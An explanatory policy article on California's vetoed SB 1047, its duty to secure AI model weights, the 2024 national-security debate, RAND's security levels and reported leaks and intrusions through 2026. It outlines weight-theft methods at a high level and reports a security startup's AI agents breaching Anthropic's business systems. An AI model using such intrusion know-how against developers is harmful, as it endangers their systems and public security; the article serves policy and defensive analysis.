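# State-mandated protection of AI model weights as a contribution to national security

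## What model weights are and what SB 1047 asked of developers

State-mandated protection of AI model weights means that a US state requires developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to guard their most powerful models against theft. California's legislature passed such a requirement in August 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Opponents had objected that national security is a federal responsibility. Supporters replied that a state helps the federal government when it makes companies secure their models, since the possible thieves include foreign intelligence services. Assessing that argument requires knowing what a thief would gain, what the bill required and what federal law required at the time.

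### What a thief gets

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. At the start of training, these numbers carry no knowledge. A computer then adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs become useful. Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs described the weights to SecurityWeek as "a very, very long series of numbers", sometimes trillions of them.

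Producing those numbers is the expensive part. RAND (2024), in its study *Securing AI Model Weights*, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Spending has since grown a great deal. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. (That sum covers everything the company runs, not a single training run.)

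Someone who copies the finished file skips all of this. RAND listed only two other things a thief would need. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), or less than $5,000 per billion. The second is the model's architecture, the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. Many engineers know the architecture, it is small enough to memorize, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

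Customers normally use a closed model through the developer's servers, where the company can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. A thief who runs a stolen copy on other machines avoids these controls and can also train the copy further to remove its built-in refusals.

A stolen copy of a model's weights gives the thief that model but not the skill to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls that skill "algorithmic insights". It is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers. The paper also reports that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen model therefore loses its edge fairly quickly, although the thief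 may learn some of the developer's methods by studying it. Weights are easier to write a law about than algorithmic insights because they are a single, identifiable and very large object.

Weight theft, which security specialists also call exfiltration, means copying weights out of a developer's custody without permission, whether by an outsider or an employee. The developer keeps its own copy and may not notice the theft. In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights, and anyone may download them. A hostile government ends up with the same file either way, but before an open release the developer can test the model and withhold it if the results are alarming, a choice it doesn't have when the weights are stolen. RAND noted that once a model is public, securing any particular copy has no value. A duty to protect weights is therefore useful only if the developer keeps them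 closed, so a government that worries about a model's spread has to consider open release as well as theft.

### Whom the bill covered, and against what

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It placed duties on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and with computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

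The definition of a developer covered any nongovernmental person or organisation that did such training, wherever it was based. It excluded government laboratories, as well as work under a federal contract to the extent that the contract's terms strictly conflicted with the bill.

Wiener aimed the bill at what it termed "critical harms", which were of four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
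- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out by a model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- conduct by a model under limited human oversight that causes harm on the same scale and would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure are also standard concerns of national defence, so a state safety bill raised the question of federal authority.

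Before training a covered model, a developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity in place, build the ability to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol that included tests for critical harm. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also protected whistleblowers and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance.

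Under these rules, developers could still lawfully release a model openly unless it posed an unreasonable risk. The cybersecurity and shutdown duties applied only to copies that the developer controlled. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Wiener presented this limit as an answer to the concerns of people who build on openly published models. Theft and accidental release, however, counted as safety incidents when they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

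### Passage and veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August, after advice from the industry, Wiener amended it heavily. The amendments dropped a planned state Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with the more familiar "reasonable care" (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

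Most of the reasons in Newsom's veto message concern how the bill chose which models to cover. Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on cost and computation ignores a system's risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted a law based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

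Newsom's veto message touched on federal authority but did not give it as a reason for the veto. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who held that California had no role in regulating AI's possible national security implications, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He mentioned that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing guidance on national security risks. This hints at a preference for waiting, but guidance is not binding, and he cited it as an example of evidence-based work, not as a reason for the state to stand aside. He did not mention model weights, theft or the bill's cybersecurity requirements. Others argued more plainly that security is a federal responsibility, including Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who welcomed the veto and, Bustamante reports, wanted the matter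 handled at federal level.

Later evidence supports Newsom's objection to the threshold, though not quite in the way he put it. In December 2026, the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that these included some that advanced the state of the art. SB 1047 would have kept its threshold at 10^26 until at least January 2027, so its duty to protect weights would not have applied to these models. Epoch AI, a research group, had warned of the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold would cover a large number of models unless regulators kept raising it.

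The models that fell below the threshold were leading general-purpose models whose makers had learned to train them more efficiently, not the small, specialised ones Newsom had in mind. That is a stronger argument for a better threshold than for no law, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations since June 2026. The bill would have partly addressed the problem by having a state agency revise the number of operations every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost condition, so models that cost less than that to train would have remained outside the law.

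### Four kinds of legal instrument

Laws that bear on weight theft work in different ways, though political debate often conflates them. A *protection duty* requires a developer to secure its weights. A *reporting duty* requires it to tell a government what security it has or what incident has occurred. A *publication duty* requires it to publish its safety and security practices, and some laws of this kind also require it to follow the practices it published. *Export control* is a federal rule on who may receive a technology, which the government usually enforces through licences.

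Larkspur AI is an invented company whose newest model is large enough for all four to apply. In March, a foreign intelligence service gets into a contractor's account and copies the weights. Larkspur discovers this in May.

| Instrument | What Larkspur must do before the theft | What follows after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Protection duty | Secure the weights to the legal standard, for instance by limiting which accounts can read them and watching for large transfers. | The authorities examine whether its defences met the standard. If they did, Larkspur has broken no rule by being robbed. |
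| Reporting duty | Describe its security to a government office, if the law asks for that. It need not improve anything. | Notify the government by a deadline, so that officials know a copy is loose. |
| Publication duty | Publish its security practices, usually with sensitive details blacked out, and under some laws keep to them. | Outsiders can compare its conduct with its promises. It need not disclose the theft unless another rule says so. |
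| Export control | Obtain a licence before it sends the weights to certain foreign recipients. | The thieves have received the weights without a licence, which they never intended to seek. |

Only the protection duty sets a security standard for the contractor's account before the theft. A publication duty can come close if it requires the company to follow its published policy, but the company decides how much that policy promises. If Larkspur had published a policy of reviewing contractor access once a year, it could have complied fully and still lost the model between reviews. A report in May cannot undo the theft, although it can help a government prepare for an adversary that now has the model. Export control covers those who choose to export weights. It protects weights against theft only where a licence carries security conditions, and then only for companies that need the licence.

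SB 1047 would have required Larkspur to secure the weights before training began, publish a redacted copy of its protocol, and report the theft to California's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill contained no instruction to pass the report on to a federal agency. California had no power to impose export controls, but the federal government turned to them soon afterwards. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Framework used the same figure of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 to identify "controlled models".

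In his reply to the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and blamed the paralysis of Congress. His complaint and his supporters' claim about security together raise two questions. Would the duties in California's bill have served national security, which is a federal responsibility? And if guarding the weights mattered that much to the nation, why had the federal government not required it?

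## The dispute of August 2024 over national security

In August 2024, with the bill close to a final vote, supporters and opponents both claimed to be defending national security. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the federal government should regulate risks to national security. Wiener answered the same day that his bill could only make the country more secure. He based this on the testing of models and did not mention theft. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, had made the argument about theft in three sentences when Wiener introduced the bill in February.

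### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the aim of developing advanced models safely but objected to regulation by a state. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. He pointed to the bill's concern with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to the state bodies that would oversee the rules, the Attorney General's office and the Board of Frontier Models. He wrote that CBRN risks were "best managed by the federal government".

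His main reason was expertise. He argued that several federal bodies have the resources and knowledge to manage an AI-related crisis and deal with its international side: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department (which contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute), the National Security Council, and the defence and intelligence agencies.

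This point is strong for weapons, because judging whether a model's advice would really help someone make a nerve agent requires knowledge that the federal government holds and partly keeps secret. The point is weaker for theft, because checking whether a company restricts access to its weights requires skill in computer security, which private auditors also have, and the bill relied on them for its yearly checks. Federal agencies still have one advantage in preventing theft, since they gather intelligence on how foreign services break into American companies.

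Kwon also warned that states would "compete with the federal government for scarce talent and resources" and so spread experts too thinly. He did not estimate how many experts California would need, and the likely number had fallen six days before his letter, when the amendments of 15 August dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, noted that a board and an existing state agency would take the division's place.

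Kwon also argued in the letter that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, while a single federal policy would help the United States lead in setting global standards and keep its advantage over China. The Biden administration had already joined the Bletchley Declaration, the G7 Hiroshima Process and the Seoul Declaration, three international agreements on AI safety. Kwon added that decisions about open and closed models overlap with investment rules and export controls, which federal authorities are best placed to manage. He also predicted that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He saw a smaller role for the states, in matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants.

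Business groups had been arguing for federal control since the spring. In April, CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, said the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and warned that SB 1047 might conflict with federal regulations.

Kwon did not mention the theft of weights or the bill's requirement to secure them. To show that the federal government was already acting, he cited the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. Those three bills would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to AI research resources and strengthened AI education. None of these measures required companies to secure their weights.

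### Lofgren's two letters

Kwon drew on an earlier letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, also drew on it when it wrote to Newsom. Lofgren rarely commented on state bills, and in the letter, sent to Wiener on 7 August, she mentioned the committee's jurisdiction to explain why she was writing (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She did not claim that a state had no right to act.

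She argued that the bill was premature because the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and there were no standard tests that would let a developer establish with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. But the bill based liability on guidance from NIST and industry that, she wrote, did not yet exist. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties, and plenty of evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She also objected to its effect on openly released models and to what she called "kill switches". She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, although she supported its protection for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster.

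*Setting the Record Straight*, by Gandhi, a vice president of Encode Justice, which was one of the bill's three sponsors, disputed Lofgren's point about guidance. It replied that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had already published detailed recommendations in July. Those recommendations were still a draft, so Lofgren was right that the final guidance did not exist.

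Lofgren's objection is stronger against the duty to test models than against the duty to secure them. In 2024, researchers were still working out how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Companies and governments had already spent decades learning to protect valuable computer files from theft, though their methods did not always stop a foreign state.

Lofgren argued openly for federal control in a second letter on 19 August, four days after the amendments. She and Anna Eshoo, another Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the State Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They thanked Wiener for improving the bill but still wanted the Assembly to reject it. State legislatures should sometimes defer to Congress "when the federal interest is substantial", they argued, and SB 1047 was such a case. But they reminded Rivas that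 they had defended California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act when others in Congress wanted federal law to override them.

They gave several reasons for treating AI differently. The United States led China in AI, but that lead was not guaranteed, and a badly designed law might damage it. AI also crosses borders, so the federal government would have to negotiate international rules. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make CBRN weapons. They wrote that California's restrictions on openly releasing dangerous models would do little, because Californians could download a model published by a developer in another state.

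The point about downloads is sound for open releases. It doesn't apply to theft in the same way, because the security duty would have followed the company rather than the location of its servers. A developer that did business in California could not have escaped the duty by moving its servers to Nevada. Still, a thief who wants a powerful model needs only one careless company, and the bill would have placed no duty on a developer with no business in California.

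### Wiener's replies and the two endorsements

Wiener answered Lofgren's first letter on 11 August. He rejected the charge that the bill dealt with science fiction. He wrote that it addressed tangible risks to national security and public safety, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and that Biden's executive order discussed similar risks. He argued that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades, apart from the law banning TikTok, and that California had repeatedly filled the gap, for instance on data privacy and net neutrality. He also corrected her on the "kill switch", which applied only to models in the developer's possession. He described the bill's main requirement as making the largest companies carry out the safety tests they had already promised, and did not claim that it would keep their models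 out of foreign hands.

Wiener's answer to OpenAI ten days later took the same approach. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office, he said that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right. Kwon had mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but he had objected only to the state's involvement, not to any requirement on developers. Wiener went too far, however, in treating this silence as an admission that the core provisions were reasonable. He listed those provisions as safety evaluation before release and the ability to shut a model down, but left out the duty to secure the model, which the bill required developers to meet before they began training.

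Wiener conceded that "ideally Congress would handle this", but Congress had not acted, and he doubted that it would. He wrote that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians' data would have had no protection. He rejected the prediction that companies would leave the state, because the bill applied to any company doing business there.

The bill's requirement that companies "thoroughly test their products for the ability to cause catastrophic harm", he then wrote, "can only strengthen our national security". Testing can help in this way if a developer finds that its model gives real help with a weapon, because it can then add safeguards or hold the model back so that the public never gets that help. But testing does not stop anyone from copying the weights, and a thief can train the safeguards out of a stolen copy. Against theft, testing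 mainly helps by showing a company which of its models most need guarding.

The word "only" is also too strong. Kwon had argued that the law would harm national security, including by spreading federal experts more thinly and weakening the American lead. Wiener responded to the fear that companies would leave, but he did not address the point about experts.

As support, Wiener cited two former defence officials, Weber and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan. Both had made their statements six months earlier in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release announcing the bill. Neither was therefore responding to OpenAI, and both had endorsed the bill before it went through a long series of amendments.

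Shanahan, a retired senior Air Force officer and the first director of the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the bill a balanced proposal that "picks up where the White House Executive Order on AI left off". He said it dealt "at the state level" with the most dangerous near-term risks to civil society and national security, and laid the groundwork for further discussion between the industry and federal, state and local governments. He therefore saw no conflict between state action and national defence, but he did not say which of the bill's duties would help or how, and he mentioned neither testing nor theft.

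Weber had been Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, which is close to the field that OpenAI wanted to reserve for federal experts. He said that adversaries' theft of a powerful AI system from a leading laboratory "would impose considerable risks on us all". Developers of the most advanced systems therefore needed to take "significant cybersecurity precautions", he said, and he was glad that SB 1047 "helps establish the necessary protective measures".

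According to Wiener's August statement, the two men had endorsed the bill because testing strengthens national security. Weber's reason, however, was the need to keep adversaries from stealing the models. His argument was the better answer to OpenAI because he identified a threat from foreign states and a duty in the bill aimed at that threat.

### Who else argued from theft

Other supporters came close to Weber's argument. The February press release cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers reported substantial or extreme worry about dangerous groups obtaining AI. A group can obtain a model by stealing it, downloading an open one or paying for an account, so the figure does not measure worry about theft alone. The release listed cybersecurity among the basic precautions the bill would require, but it described the danger to national security as the possible results of reckless development,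 such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The campaign for the bill followed the same pattern. Its explanatory page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that developers would have to adopt cybersecurity precautions before training, and warned of severe consequences for national security if they developed AI irresponsibly. It did not connect the two by explaining what a foreign government might do with a stolen model. Gandhi's reply to the House Democrats does not argue from the risk of theft either. When the Assembly passed the bill, the sponsors' statements in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* praised its safety tests and guardrails.

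In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also recommended the bill chiefly as a defence against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". Their analysis did list protections against unauthorized access among the things a developer must put in place before training. The bill's drafters had also thought about spies, since the text defined an "advanced persistent threat" as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, which typically tries to establish itself inside an organisation's systems to copy information out or disrupt the organisation's work.

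Anthropic had reason to care about theft, since it holds weights that a foreign government might want. Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly in July that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. By 21 August the text included many of its suggestions, and Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. Andrews, in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, quotes the company as finding the burden of compliance feasible given "the importance of averting catastrophic misuse". Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, summarises the key benefits in the letter as openness with the public about safety and pressure on companies to invest in reducing risk. Misuse may include the use of a stolen model, but neither journalist reports that the company cited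 theft as a reason to support the bill.

This gap probably exists because nobody was attacking the cybersecurity duty. Opponents criticized the bill's rules on testing, liability and shutdown and its effects on open models, and supporters defended it on those points. As a result, the part of the bill most clearly relevant to foreign adversaries received very little public debate.

### The argument in five premises

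Weber's three sentences leave several steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument that a state helps national security by making developers guard their weights needs these premises:

1. The theft of a powerful model's weights harms national security.
2. Developers left to themselves protect their weights too little.
3. A legal duty imposed by a state would raise the level of protection.
4. No federal duty already does so.
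5. State enforcement would not obstruct federal action.

If the first three hold, the duty brings a benefit. That benefit is new because there is no federal duty, and California does not cancel it through obstruction.

None of the opponents denied that theft would harm national security. Lofgren's doubts about mass casualties are relevant to part of that claim, because a stolen model is less dangerous if it cannot help to build a weapon. But she, Eshoo and OpenAI all wanted to preserve America's lead over China, and a rival that copies the best American model narrows that lead without paying for the training. Their concern about China is therefore a reason to accept Weber's premise.

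Opponents argued mainly that the bill would get in the way of federal policy. OpenAI said that state laws would draw experts away from federal agencies and fragment national policy, CalChamber feared inconsistent rules, and Lofgren and Eshoo held that states should defer to Congress on this subject. Gandhi replied that Congress could always pass a law that overrode California's. Newsom later vetoed the bill, but he too rejected the idea that the state had no role. Wiener did not answer OpenAI's point about scarce experts, and no opponent explained how a federal agency would be hindered if California required companies to guard their weights better. If Washington later set a stricter standard, companies that already met California's would have less left to do.

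OpenAI and CalChamber indirectly challenged the claim that no federal duty existed by describing the federal government as already working on AI safety. After the veto, Lofgren similarly said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". But none of them pointed to a federal rule that required private developers to protect their weights. Wiener and Gandhi were right that Congress had left a gap, though neither mentioned security when describing it.

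The debate paid too little attention to whether a state duty would improve protection. Lofgren and Eshoo doubted that the bill would keep anyone from building CBRN weapons, but they were thinking of open release. *A major flaw in SP1047 re APTs and sophisticated threat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered a sharper challenge from outside the official exchange. It criticised the bill over advanced persistent threats and warned readers against believing the cybersecurity industry's claims. If a determined intelligence service can get past any defence that a company could reasonably build, a duty of reasonable care would stop criminals and careless insiders but not the adversaries Weber had in mind. Neither Wiener nor his sponsors answered this objection in their August statements.

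The five premises also leave out the law's drawbacks. OpenAI and the House Democrats argued that SB 1047 would slow American developers or drive them away, and a country that falls behind in AI may lose more security than it gains from better-guarded models. This is a serious objection to the bill as a whole, but it is hard to apply to the security duty alone. A company already has reasons to keep rivals from copying its most expensive product, and none of these opponents named that duty as a reason to leave California.

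Nobody outright denied the remaining premise, that developers protect their weights too little. OpenAI came closest when it wrote that the provisions of Biden's executive order "reinforced our existing practices", which implies that the company was already behaving responsibly. Supporters expressed distrust of the industry in general terms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who backed the bill, wrote in an opinion piece quoted by Andrews that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", but he was discussing safety tests.

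Wiener made this premise harder to defend by calling the bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. A legal duty would change little unless the companies were breaking those promises or might break them under commercial pressure. Wiener told Lofgren, reasonably, that the public should not have to rely on promises that no one could enforce. But he offered no evidence about how well the companies were guarding their weights, and neither did OpenAI or Lofgren.

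## How exposed developers are to theft

RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* a few months before the two sides argued over SB 1047 in August 2024, so a standard for judging developers' security was already available. The study covers who might try to steal a model, how they would do it, and what a company would need to stop them.

### RAND's yardstick

The study's six researchers, five from RAND and one from Pattern Labs, interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The rest were security professionals, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The researchers also looked for real attacks in which each method of theft had worked.

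RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting software that the company has not updated, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others rely on insiders, such as bribing an engineer or getting a spy hired. Some cost very little. The report mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Defences against one group of methods do little against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model to a bribed employee.

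RAND then sorted attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. It asked the experts to estimate each grade's chance of succeeding with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight of the methods looked infeasible for the three lower grades but feasible for state attackers. A company that prepares only for criminals may overlook those eight.

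From this work RAND built five security levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the defences would probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
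| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to the outside world, supervision of everyone who enters; eight independent layers |

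The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the model file being large. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte a second, copying the whole model takes about 23 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

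SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND described as one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Protection against a rogue employee begins at SL3.

RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The main difficulty is that customers use models over the internet, and RAND did not believe that a company could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with the products and methods then on the market. It proposed developing special hardware that would hold the weights and offer only a narrow interface for using them. Some of the changes, such as redesigning data centres, might take years.

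These levels rest on the judgement of experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 would keep out every attacker, and others that no system could ever significantly hinder the best state operations. The objection on the Effective Altruism Forum that a determined intelligence service will get past any reasonable defence was therefore within the range of informed opinion.

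But RAND's grades also suggest an answer to that objection. The top cyber powers can run the operations that SL4 is meant to stop more than a hundred times a year, but they mount only a handful of the top-priority operations that SL5 is meant to stop. A company that moves from SL2 to SL4 is still not safe from China or Russia, but it forces them to use one of these scarce and expensive operations against it, and they may have other uses for those.

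### Protection in 2026

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in September 2024 that no company was meeting SL3 (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Belfield did not assess the companies individually, and outsiders could hardly have done so because companies keep the details of their defences secret.

Since then some developers have published security standards and specified which attackers they intend to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied its "ASL-3" standard to a new model. The measures included more than a hundred security controls, among them limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers outside government, but Anthropic does not promise that it will stop the most capable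 states. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a category that included employees with access to systems that process the weights.

Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale in its February 2025 framework. It recommended protection roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It added that these measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies took them.

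These are serious commitments, but each company sets its own and can change them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts with nominees from over 30 countries, found large differences across the industry. Some developers commit to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security. The review also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

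RAND was more positive about basic security in its July 2026 report on algorithmic insights. It judged that most leading developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels, because these are close to standard industry practice. The report is about protecting know-how, but much of the basic work, such as controlling network access, is the same for weights.

The same month, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) set out an agenda for the whole field, based on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights in a sealed area while it uses them, ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. RAND had recommended both technologies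 in 2024, when its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, but both still needed work two years later.

The agenda only partly helps the case for a state law. It calls for public investment in security measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially", which supports the premise that developers left to themselves protect too little. But several of its main remedies are federal ones that California cannot carry out, such as deterring China and sharing classified intelligence about Chinese hackers. The seventh item is to develop protocols for auditing the security of AI companies. SB 1047 would have relied on private auditors, who would have had no settled method for this work.

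Three of the agenda's authors have money at stake. They work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security testing and auditing to AI companies, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and say that independent reviewers checked the recommendations with it in mind. Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Irregular also helped to write both the 2024 study and the 2026 agenda, and Lahav informally reviewed the international report. State attackers could probably succeed according to all three documents, but these findings are not independent because the documents share contributors.

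### What thieves are known to have taken

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. None of the incidents described below that came to light between then and early December 2026 was one either.

Weights have also leaked without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. RAND knew of at least one leading model whose weights had leaked irretrievably, and of a second leak that arguably counted as another such case. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases the developer had shared the weights, and a recipient or someone close to one passed them on.

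In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models, so no weights were stolen. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not consider the breach a threat to national security. They may have been right, but OpenAI made that judgement alone and had an interest in avoiding bad publicity.

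Anthropic had a similar intrusion in October 2026, when Cathedral, a security startup, set AI agents to look for a way into the company. The agents got in through software from outside suppliers, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays The Washington Post's account, reports that the flaws were in administration and sales programs and that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that it did not affect model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications.

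Cathedral and Anthropic each had a reason to describe the episode in its own favour, but they agree that a startup's automated agents needed less than half a day to get into the business systems of a company that takes pride in its security. Nothing suggests that the agents got near the weights. Crónica Viva quotes Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition, as calling the practice of connecting outside applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

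Insiders account for two more cases. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account from May 2022 while secretly working with technology companies in China. He got past Google's monitoring by pasting text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDF files. Google discovered the early uploads only at the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after they began. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights. A rival could use the files to build machines for training models, and that ability may be worth more in the long run than one model.

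The other insider case is still before the courts. In October 2026, authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI had found the device in a San Francisco office around 30 September and saw no sign that anyone had gained access to its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). A microphone in a meeting room can record research ideas and business plans, but not the weights themselves, which are terabytes of numbers.

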